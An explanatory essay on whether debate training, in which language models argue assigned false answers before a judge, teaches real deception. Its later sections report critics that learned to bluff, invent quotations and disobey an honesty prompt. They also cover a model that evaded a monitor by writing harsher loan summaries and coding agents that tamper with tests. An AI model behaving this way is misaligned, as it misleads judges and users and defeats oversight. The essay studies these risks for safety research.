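# Whether training models to argue false sides teaches them real deception

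## How debate training gives a model a false answer to defend

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a language model argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge decides who won, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) uses that verdict as the reward to train the model to win more often. In much of the work on debate, one side has to argue for a wrong answer.

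Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*, where they also raised the concern that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible "sounds similar to training for deception". How similar the two are depends partly on who chooses the answer a model defends, what earns the reward, and which part of the trained system people later use.

### Why a judge might need help

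Developers already train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that rate well. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, et al., 2023) points out that when they cannot, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

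Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. Still other tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. One could train a system to point out flaws, but a person may also be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so somebody has to criticise the criticism, and then criticise that. In a debate, this continues until the dispute comes down to a point that the judge can settle. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

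In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, and may be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to rely on, not a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which has its own body of theory.

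In this original version, neither debater has to lie. The debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage, because no player is given the job of fooling the judge. But their own experiments depart from this design. In one, two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels to a judge that cannot see the rest, and the experimenters decide in advance which program is honest and which is the liar. Their reason was that if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a player trained to play well would end up honest.

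### From the verdict to the weights

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how probable each next word is, given the text so far. The model may write different arguments in response to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning uses that variation. The model produces many attempts, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The score doesn't identify what was good about an attempt, so the update slightly favours everything in a high-scoring one. Over many rounds, the features that reliably occur with high scores come to dominate.

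In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2023) gives an example in which one debater argues for answer A, the other argues for answer B, and the judge ends up 75% confident in A. Debater A then gets a small positive reward, and debater B gets a small negative one.

The exact amounts depend on the scoring rule. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses the judge's confidence itself. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) uses the difference between the judge model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) for the two answers. A 75% to 25% split corresponds to a difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Michael and colleagues scored human debaters, who competed on a leaderboard,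 by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their side.

| Scoring rule | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence (Arnesen and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Difference in logits (Radhakrishnan) | +1.10 | −1.10 |
| Log of judge's probability (Michael and colleagues) | −0.42 | −2.00 |

None of these rules includes a term for whether the answer is true. When a debater wins, training makes that kind of speech more likely by the same amount, whether the debater defended the right answer by quoting the decisive passage or the wrong answer by quoting a misleading passage with great assurance.

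Debater B's case is less obvious. One might think that a debater stuck with a false answer simply loses, collects its low reward and learns to stop. But where the protocol picked the answer, there is nothing to stop doing except arguing badly. The training method of Arnesen and colleagues makes this plain. They use a version of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of outputs, and both speeches in a pair defend the same side of the same debate. Say that one speech for B leaves the judge 25% confident in B, and another leaves the judge at 10%. Both lose. The method nevertheless turns the two rewards into a target, the probability that the first speech is the better one:

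P(first better than second) = σ(γ × 0.25 − γ × 0.10)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ is a constant that the experimenters choose. If γ were 10, the target would be about 0.82. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the model's relative preference for the first speech, measured against the starting model, closer to that target. A second constant keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. So the model learns to defend B better even in debates that B loses, whether B is true or false.

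### Two ways of ending up with a falsehood

In the first design, the protocol assigns each debater an answer to defend. Radhakrishnan trained models this way, as did Arnesen and colleagues. Their questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. The debaters can read the text, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote, which software checks against the original. Arnesen and colleagues pair the correct answer with the wrong answer that human annotators marked as most tempting, so each debate has one true side and one false one. Because the same model argues both sides, half of its speeches defend the false answer.

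In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of debate, mainly by prompting models and selecting their most persuasive outputs. They gave both debaters nearly identical prompts containing the rules, the debater's assigned answer and the transcript so far.

One reason to assign sides is that two copies of the same model, if they choose freely, may well choose the same answer and have little to argue about. Bowman gave another reason when an audience member objected that people usually find the truth through something closer to peer review, in which authors defend what they believe. He replied that this works for people because we can assume that someone who wants to argue for a claim believes it. He did not want to assume this of language models, and he thought a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are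 somewhat suspect, was a better comparison. He also expected that debates on open-ended questions would give models more say in what they defend.

The second design has a proposer and a critic, called Alice and Bob in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob writes a critique of it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The experimenters sample the judge eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, before any penalties for bad formatting or exceeding the word limit. In a longer version, Alice also writes a rebuttal before the judge votes.

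Alice chooses her own answer, and she may give a wrong one by mistake or because it looks more convincing. Bob's reward rises only as the judge turns against Alice, so whenever she is right, he gets more reward by arguing for a false conclusion. Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts for him. The first conflicts with this incentive. It describes him as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty is to the truth and who should confirm a correct solution, but if he does so and all eight votes go to Alice, he gets nothing. The second prompt fits the reward better. Under it, Bob must present the strongest evidence against the solution. If he can find no error, he is instructed not to call the solution correct but to direct the judge to the part that most needs checking. He could follow that instruction without asserting anything false, even though he would be working towards a mistaken verdict.

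The designs also differ in how often a debater has to argue the false side. When sides are assigned, the share stays at half. When a critic argues against a proposer's answer, the critic's share rises with the proposer's accuracy. If Alice, the proposer, solves 70 of 100 problems, Bob argues against a right answer in 70 debates, and if training raises her score to 90, he does so in 90.

Some critics don't face this pressure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the proposal. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separate "assigned-role" debates from "open" ones, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway. The opponent in an open debate still has to take the other side, so it argues for a false answer whenever the first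 debater is right.

### One model in both chairs

Most debate training uses self-play, in which a single set of weights produces both Alice's and Bob's arguments, and only the prompt determines which side the model argues. Irving and colleagues wanted the players evenly matched, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute, and using the same weights for both is an easy way to match them. Kenton and colleagues also note that separate weights would double the memory needed.

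For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, say Bob's critique. It generates the earlier turns once and holds them fixed. Then it samples several critiques of the same solution, continues the debate from each one to a verdict, and uses the resulting rewards to update the model on the critiques alone. For other problems it picks Alice's turn instead. In the two-turn version, roughly half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half trains it as Bob. Both halves update the same weights, so the network that learns to attack correct solutions is also the one that writes them.

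In the DeepMind experiments, each player reasons at length in a private section that neither the judge nor the opponent can read, then gives its visible response. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a similar scratchpad. A critic can therefore work out privately that Alice's answer is right and then publicly attack it, without the private conclusion affecting the judge's vote, which is based on the visible text. Irving and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, letting each debater read the other's internal activations (the numbers that the network computes as it runs) from earlier turns. They thought this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

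### Training without an opponent

Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with set-ups that have none. Michael and colleagues introduced one called consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. The judge can ask questions but hears from no opponent. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, because ordinary feedback might sometimes reward a model for misleading people, whereas consultancy requires it to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Arnesen and colleagues removed the judge's questions and trained consultants to maximise the judge's confidence in whichever side they were assigned. A trained consultant is thus the nearest thing in this literature to a model trained purely to persuade, with no opponent to expose it.

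The other comparison assigns no answer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), as Kenton and colleagues set it up, Alice solves the problem, the judge model reads her solution, and its votes are her reward. Bob does not take part. The judge is smaller and less capable than the model it supervises, and its weights stay frozen, so the model can find any systematic mistakes the judge makes. Winning approval through these mistakes rather than by being right is called judge hacking, which the critic is meant to make harder.

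The judge in these experiments is a model partly for practical reasons. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that no program can grade writing or open-ended research, and that a single attempt at a long task may run to millions of words or word fragments, too many for people to read quickly. They expect current models to supply rewards for training the next generation, while people design the debate rules and audit the results.

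### Which part people would use

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train the model, which can then give its answer without debating. Likewise, after training with their own protocol, Brown-Cohen and Kenton would keep only Alice's first response and discard everything after it. They accept that Bob may lie, as long as his attacks make Alice's answers more accurate. But if Alice and Bob share weights, the deployed network is the same one that played Bob, so discarding him only means no longer prompting the model to play him.

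Bowman's plan uses the debate itself to answer questions. A human judge answers each question with the help of two debaters, and people rely on the judge's conclusion, which may be that neither side has made its case. Such a system would keep producing arguments for false answers for as long as anyone used it, but the judge would know that one of the two debaters is defending the wrong side.

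## When arguing an assigned falsehood is lying or deceiving

If the judge knows that one of the two debaters has to defend a wrong answer, that debater may not be lying by defending it. Ordinary usage gives little guidance because people often use "lying" and "deceiving" interchangeably. Philosophers distinguish the two, and the difference matters in most cases that arise in debate training.

### What the words mean

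According to *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition of lying has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement can still be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. Under this definition, the prisoner lied even though he didn't mislead anyone about where his comrade was.

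Lying depends on what the speaker believes, so the number of wrong answers defended in debate training doesn't tell us the number of lies. When a protocol assigns a debater the wrong answer to a reading question, an answer key determines which answer is wrong. A debater that has misread the story and believes the wrong answer isn't lying when it defends that answer, and a debater assigned the right answer might be lying if it believes that answer is wrong.

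Philosophers disagree most about the fourth condition. Thomas Carson describes a witness who is afraid of the defendant and gives false testimony that he doesn't intend anyone in court to believe. Carson thinks the witness still lies, because he warrants, or at least implicitly guarantees, the truth of what he says. Critics reply that if everyone already knows the testimony is false, it is unclear what he is still guaranteeing. On Carson's view, two hardened negotiators who each know that the other misstates his limits aren't lying when they say "That is the highest I can go", since neither offers the words as a guarantee. Don Fallis at first defined lying similarly, as saying what one believes to be false while believing that a norm against doing so is in force. On views of this kind, lying is asserting what one believes to be false in a setting where people offer assertions as true.

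Deceiving is intentionally bringing someone to hold a belief that one takes to be false. It doesn't require a false statement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a palter. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* adds that people can also deceive without lying by acting misleadingly or deliberately withholding information. Lying, in turn, doesn't require trying to deceive, as Carson's witness shows. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving requires that someone be fooled.

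*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome", citing Ward and others' *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) among the sources for the definition. This definition excludes honest mistakes and known falsehoods that a system states without intending to mislead.

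The word "entity" is also useful because it includes judges that are not people. On the traditional definition of lying, nobody can lie to something they believe is not a person, such as a goldfish or a robot, though some philosophers reject this restriction. A person can still lie to a bank by typing false answers into its cash machine, because the answers reach people. In many debate experiments, the judge is a language model. It would be odd if a critic stopped deceiving whenever the experimenters replaced a human judge with a model and changed nothing else.

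### Five hard cases

| Speaker | Offers it as true? | Believes it false? | Intends to mislead? | Audience knows the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor on stage | No | Usually | No | Yes |
| Defence lawyer | Not on her own word | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Student whose side was drawn by lot | Not on his own word | Sometimes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Critic who calls a sound proof unconvincing | Partly | Yes, if it found no error | Yes, if it found no error | Depends on what the judge knows |
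| Critic who invents a quotation | Yes | Yes, unless it misremembers | Yes, unless it misremembers | Yes, and they call for real quotations |

The actor is the easiest case. He says false things on stage, but he isn't lying, because he doesn't intend the audience to believe them and the audience knows this. He would be lying only in an unusual case, such as if he delivered a line about his life being too short so that people would think he was really dying.

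A defence lawyer who thinks her client is guilty still wants the jury to acquit. In the eighteenth century, James Boswell asked Samuel Johnson whether pretending to be convinced impairs a lawyer's honesty. *Boswell on Johnson on Lawyering* records Johnson's answer that everybody knows the lawyer is paid for showing warmth, so it is "properly no dissimulation". Johnson also advised lawyers not to be confident in their own opinion that a case is bad, since that is for the judge to decide. So the jury doesn't take the lawyer's speech as her personal testimony, and she may not have made up her mind about the case.

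Johnson's point about what everybody knows works better against a charge of lying than against a charge of deceiving. Smith and colleagues use a bluffing poker player as an example of tactical deception. His opponents are on guard because they know the rules allow bluffing, and he may not have said a word, but he is still trying to make an opponent believe that his hand is better than it is.

A student who argues a side assigned at random has a better excuse than the lawyer. A tournament judge decides who argued better and can award the round to a side he thinks is wrong, so nobody has to believe anything false. In debate training, the judge decides which answer is right. A model that knows its assigned answer is false is therefore rewarded for producing the kind of belief described in the definition of deceiving. This makes its position closer to that of the lawyer or the poker player than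 to that of the student.

Suppose Bob, the critic in the proposer-and-critic design, has privately checked a sound proof and found no error. If he tells the judge that the proof is unconvincing, he is probably misreporting his own view, but "unconvincing" is so vague that it is hard to show he said anything definitely false. He could instead say only that step four most needs checking, which may be true. If he says this so that the judge will reject the proof, and doesn't mention that he has checked step four himself, he is doing what Mary did.

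How misleading this is depends on what the judge knows. If the judge knows that Bob objects to every solution, the fact that he objects is no evidence against this one, and only the content of his objection matters. Bob's attack might also leave the judge undecided, having lost a true belief without gaining a false one. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping people from true beliefs can count as deception, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys this dispute.

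A critic who invents a quotation has far less of an excuse. In a debate about a long story that the judge can't see, a critic might write that the captain says "I never boarded the ship" when the story contains no such line. This is a false claim about the text, and it helps the critic only if the judge believes the line is real. The judge's knowledge of the rules, which partly excused the other speakers, makes this worse. A judge who knows that both debaters are advocates will discount their opinions and suspect them of selecting evidence, and so has to rely on the evidence itself. Debaters offer quotations as genuine even when nobody takes their opinions as sincere. Johnson, who didn't mind pretended warmth, also told Boswell that a lawyer must not tell lies to a judge.

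Warning the judge that any quotation may be invented would make the critic's invented quotation something like a bluff, but it would also leave the judge no reason to give weight to any quotation, real or not. A judge who can't see the story would then have little left to decide by. The excuse for one-sided argument therefore can't extend to fabricated evidence without ruining the debate. The remaining defence is that the critic believed the quotation was real. Language models do misremember texts, and fabricated quotations have turned up in debate training, so this defence needs checking against what the model believed.

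### The same objection, made about students

Boswell also worried that a lawyer might "put on the same mask in common life". Johnson thought a lawyer would no more do this than a man who earns his living by tumbling on his hands would keep tumbling when he should walk on his feet.

American debate coaches later argued over the same worry. Greene and Hicks, in *Debating Conviction*, date the dispute from 1954 to 1966. Tournaments by then expected students to argue for the season's resolution in half of the preliminary rounds and against it in the other half. In the 1954–55 season, the resolution was that the United States should diplomatically recognize the communist government of China. The service academies at West Point and Annapolis refused to debate it, as did a group of teachers colleges and some schools in Virginia. The academies didn't want cadets in uniform to speak against American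 foreign policy. Others feared that arguing for recognition would make students more open to communist propaganda.

Richard Murphy's *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957) directed the objection at the practice itself. According to Greene and Hicks, Murphy regarded debate as a form of public speaking, in which a "public statement is a public commitment". A tournament that required students to argue both sides therefore required some of them to break that norm. In the terms used above, Murphy took a debate speech to be an assertion. Defenders of the practice denied this and saw debate as a teaching laboratory where students could safely try out arguments and beliefs.

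Dennis Day replied more boldly that the danger to democracy came from people with too much conviction, and that students who had to state their opponents' case would transfer some of their own conviction to debate as a way of making decisions. Steiner and Panetta (2021) draw on Star Muir's 1993 defence of debating both sides to argue that it teaches students to evaluate evidence as well as to speak persuasively. *The Project and Switch Side Debate* reports that critics still call it sophistry.

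Day's reply concedes to Murphy that the exercise changes students by loosening the tie between what they say and what they believe. This change is the main subject of Greene and Hicks's earlier article, *Lost convictions* (2005), which describes the practice as "separating speech from conviction". Day welcomed the change because he expected students to become more tolerant, but someone who expected them to become glib would regret it. Murphy could therefore be wrong that a debate speech is a dishonest act and still be right to worry about the students who give such speeches every weekend.

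### Skill, tendency and reflex

Johnson's tumbler can walk on his hands but has no disposition to do it in the street. A language model has the capability to deceive if it can do so when someone asks for it or rewards it. It has the disposition if it tends to deceive when nobody has asked it to. Experimenters can test the capability by giving the model a false answer to defend and measuring how often it convinces a judge. They can test the disposition by asking it ordinary questions, with no debate or assigned side, and checking whether it misleads people. A model can do well on the first test without misleading anyone in the second. Testing whether arguing assigned sides changes students' disposition would mean following them for years, but experimenters can ask a model the same questions before and after training.

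A model may also produce false sentences by reflex, with no view about what anyone will believe. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, perhaps because whining has opened the door before. A poker player, at the top of the scale, acts because of the effect he expects to have on another person's mind. Smith and colleagues would put a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name near the opossum and the dog.

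Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that is hard to place on this scale. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarises loan applications and another copy of it decides on them. The training data reward favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learns to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which gets past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal information or a habit of writing more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it is a habit, given how narrow the training was, but think it would take further investigation to tell.

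Debate training could build habits in the same way. If judges tend to side with critiques containing the words "the text explicitly states", training makes those words more probable, whether or not the model has any idea what the judge believes. To test whether a behaviour is a habit or a tactic, experimenters can change the target's situation and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner has probably just learned that whining works. In debate, experimenters could sometimes tell the critic that the judge has the full story and will look up every quotation. If the critic invents quotations only when the judge can't check them, that is evidence of a tactic, though the critic might instead have learned a more elaborate habit.

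A reflex can also do harm, but Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception because developers can measure and correct many simpler faults, such as flattery, by testing how a model behaves. A model that deceives strategically might behave well during those tests.

### Why the contrary belief is hard to establish

To show that a debater is lying or deceiving, we have to show that it believes its assigned answer is false. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. If we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can often work out what it believes, and it is usually safe to guess that it wants food or safety. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, and its only actions in conversation are more sentences. If a man says he isn't worried about burglars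 but then bolts the door, his action is evidence that he is worried. If a model says A in one conversation and B in another, we have no separate action to help us tell which it believes.

A debater may pick answer A when simply asked, then argue for B because the protocol assigned it B. It may believe A and be trying to fool the judge, or it may be playing a part. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, a test of honesty in which one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whose President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and voice. When the researchers told models they could stop role-playing, they almost always did. When asked, larger and newer models also tended to judge most of the MASK prompts implausible, although Smith and colleagues caution that the question itself may have drawn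 attention to the artificiality.

A prompt can also change what a model believes, at least during a conversation. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. This didn't happen when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, and that its answers were better described as honest. An instruction to defend answer B looks more like a request to pretend, but a debater could still come to accept B during the debate, and it would then be arguing sincerely.

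Standard fine-tuning on examples shapes what a model does, but its beliefs may or may not follow, as Smith and colleagues point out. A model that has learned to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Researchers have tried to plant a known belief by training a model on many documents from a fictional world where the belief is true. This sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, so they still have to test whether the model holds it. Questioning the model is the obvious test, but a model that is keeping up a lie will answer those questions falsely too.

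The private reasoning that some debate protocols allow can help show what a debater believes and intends. If Bob writes there that the proof is sound, and that he will attack step four because the judge is likely to doubt it, he has stated both the contrary belief and the intention. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on such explicit statements sound for current models. They don't think the absence of such statements shows honesty, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, and more capable models may be able to deceive without writing the plan down. Other researchers have therefore tried to determine what a persuading model believes without relying on its own account.

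## The objection set out premise by premise

Researchers have worried about what debate training teaches since the method was introduced, though usually in only a sentence or two. Irving and colleagues wrote that one advantage of letting both players choose their own answers is that "we are not explicitly training agents for deception". A protocol that assigns sides, or rewards a critic for attacking every answer, gives up this advantage.

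On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan raised a common form of the worry, that very capable systems might come up with arguments that "humans erroneously find extremely convincing". His guest, Beth Barnes, who was then at OpenAI and had run debate experiments with human debaters, called this "definitely a problem". She suggested questioning a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which wouldn't have access to the later statements its answers needed to match. She also suggested banning suspect styles of argument and stopping short of the most persuasive argument that training could find. She thought many of the problems that first come to mind were fixable, but was "still not confident that it's all fine overall".

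An explainer by an organisation that runs AI safety courses, BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, warns that debate could "teach models to optimise for persuasive outputs rather than accurate ones". This is a worry about the model that comes out of training, whereas Filan's was about the judge getting a wrong answer. Neither he nor BlueDot Impact went on to ask whether the model would mislead people when nobody had set up a debate. That takes further premises:

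1. The reward pays a debater for winning even when its side is false.
2. On a false side, misleading the judge raises the chance of winning.
3. So training strengthens the model's ability to mislead.
4. That ability sits in weights that developers will deploy.

*Capability conclusion:* the deployed model is better at misleading people than it would have been without debate training.

5. Training also strengthens a tendency to mislead, and this tendency extends beyond the debating role.
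6. Deployment offers occasions for it.

*Disposition conclusion:* the deployed model sometimes misleads people when nobody has asked it to.

The word here is "mislead" rather than "deceive" because the reward doesn't depend on what the debater believes. All six premises could be true of a model that had learned only habits. Either conclusion amounts to real deception only if the model also thinks its claims are false and intends people to believe them.

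### Conceding against bluffing

Suppose that Alice, the proposer, has solved a problem correctly. If Bob, the critic, concedes, the judge accepts her solution and Bob earns 0. He can also bluff by claiming to have found an error in a sound step. If the bluff fools the judge one time in ten, its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

The bluff fails nine times in ten and still beats conceding, because failure costs Bob nothing that he would otherwise have had.

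Let q be the probability that Bob bluffs and p the probability that a bluff works. His average reward is q × p. Suppose training adjusts a single number, which a logistic function turns into q. The slope of the average reward with respect to that number is q(1 − q)p. The slope is positive if Bob sometimes bluffs, sometimes concedes, and his bluffs sometimes work. Training then pushes him towards bluffing, though slowly if bluffs almost never work. If he never bluffs, the slope is zero and he has no successful bluffs to learn from.

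Kenton and colleagues observed a shift of this kind. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even though Alice was getting more problems right by then and an honest critic would have conceded more often. The "Honest Broker" prompt, which told Bob to confirm correct solutions, didn't prevent the change, and he learned the same nitpicking under both prompts. Some of his complaints were about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but even one vote is worth 0.125, while a concession is worth nothing.

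Now suppose Bob loses c when a bluff fails. Bluffing earns p − (1 − p)c on average, while conceding still earns 0, so bluffing pays only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a bluff works one time in ten, conceding is better whenever c is above about 0.11.

The judge can't identify which objections are bluffs, so it can only penalize Bob whenever it rejects his objection, even though he will sometimes have been right.

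| Bob's move | No cost | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluff that works 1 time in 10 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.80 |
| Bluff that works 3 times in 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.40 |
| True objection that the judge accepts 4 times in 10 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.20 |

A penalty of 0.2 deters Bob from bluffing while he is clumsy, but bluffing becomes worthwhile again if he is persuasive enough to succeed three times in ten. He could reach that level by practising on real errors. A penalty of 1 deters bluffing in both cases, but it also makes Bob better off keeping quiet about a real mistake that the judge is slow to accept. Judges can be this slow. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was, and he improved only slowly. They thought the judge was probably too stubborn or the feedback too noisy.

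Irving and colleagues proposed that judges punish misleading behaviour when the other player exposes it. The other player needs a turn to do that, but in the two-turn protocol Bob speaks last, so Alice cannot answer him.

### What would make each premise false

Anyone can check premise 1, that a model is rewarded for winning even when its side is false, by reading the scoring rule. It is true when sides are assigned and when a critic's reward is one minus the proposer's. It was false in the side experiment just described, where Bob's reward depended on the reference answers. But a developer who has reference answers can use them to train Alice directly and has little need for a debate. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, but those preliminary runs did no better than training Alice without an opponent.

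Premise 2, that misleading the judge helps on a false side, would be false if misleading arguments won no more often than candid ones. One could test this by separating Bob's critiques of correct solutions into those that invent errors or quotations and those that don't, then comparing how often each kind wins the judge's vote. The result would depend heavily on the judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. This judge was easy to sway, and Bob relied mainly on bluffs against it, making up direct quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. The stronger judge was persuaded when he pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped. Every sentence of such a critique can be accurate, but the critique still misleads if it leaves the judge thinking that a correct answer is wrong.

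The fall in concessions doesn't establish premise 3, which is about skill, because Bob may have become more willing to attack without getting better at it. Kenton and colleagues got more direct evidence by playing saved versions of Bob from slightly different points in training against the same version of Alice. Later versions beat her more often over roughly the first quarter of training, but there was no consistent improvement after that. Bob could have won more often by catching more of Alice's real errors, though. The premise would be false if his success rate stayed flat on the problems she had solved correctly.

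Arnesen and colleagues found that model judges answered questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. If such training mostly taught models to mislead, accuracy should have dropped. The result doesn't refute premise 3, because debaters may have become better at misleading but improved even more at exposing each other. Training consultants to persuade a judge with no opponent present produced no such gain in accuracy.

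The skill that training strengthens may also be too narrow to count as an ability to mislead people. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe Bob using bold type and capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They found much of this silly, and it might work only on one small judge model. In the early experiments behind *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the debater learned a similar trick. It opened its case for a wrong answer by granting that the right answer looked correct at first glance. This stopped being a problem once the experimenters trained the judge alongside the debater. If a debater loses its advantage whenever it faces a new judge, it has learned the quirks of the judge it was trained with. Human judges would make a better test, since the objection is about misleading people.

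Premise 4 would be false if developers kept the critic in separate weights and never deployed them. But the deployed model would still retain whatever Alice learns about persuasion. When Kenton and colleagues gave Alice a rebuttal turn in front of the weakened judge, the model also wrote in capital letters and made accusations against Bob. Developers would discard Alice's rebuttals at deployment, but people would still use the weights that produced them.

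All four of these premises can be true of a model that never misleads anyone outside a debate. Training raises the probability of misleading text after a prompt that assigns Bob's role, but it may or may not raise that probability after other prompts. Researchers call it role conditioning when a behaviour appears only with its role. Premise 5 would be false if models answered ordinary questions as honestly after debate training as before it, including questions where a false answer would please the user and probably escape notice. That result would refute the conclusion about disposition but not the one about capability. A model could also become more likely to mislead without becoming better at it.

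Kenton and colleagues' case for debate gives some reason to take premise 5 seriously. They fear that a coding agent that often earns reward by tampering with the tests of its own work may come to act in general as though the ends justify the means, an example of emergent misalignment. They want debate to catch such tampering before training rewards it. But the same fear seems to apply to a critic who earns reward with invented quotations. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney and say the protocol is working correctly when he lies, so they could reply that he is doing his job while the coding agent is subverting its own. This reply better fits the prompt that tells Bob to present the strongest evidence against Alice, although even that prompt doesn't ask him to fabricate evidence. The Honest Broker prompt tells Bob to confirm correct solutions, and he earns his reward by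 disobeying it, much as the coding agent does.

Premise 6, that deployment offers occasions to mislead, would be false if someone who could check the model's answers always did. This is unlikely, because debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't easily check. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes another sort of occasion, predicting demand for persuasive AI from digital advertising, an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and from propaganda, worth tens of billions. These customers matter mainly to the capability conclusion, because they would ask for persuasion, and a model with no tendency to mislead anyone unasked could still be very useful to them.

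### Whether models can already do this

Someone could accept the capability conclusion but think it unimportant. Large language models can already argue for falsehoods on request, so debate training may add little to that ability. This reply doesn't answer the disposition conclusion, since a model that can argue for falsehoods when asked may still never do so otherwise.

There is some evidence for the reply. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that, before any reinforcement learning, the researchers checked whether their models could argue reasonably for wrong answers as well as right ones. They worried that the models might refuse or reason in an obviously confused way, but the results were good enough to go ahead. They could also make a debater more convincing without training it, by generating several arguments and keeping the one that most raised the judge's confidence.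 But training produced further gains on top of those from selection. How much this counts against the reply depends on how large the gain from training was on false sides.

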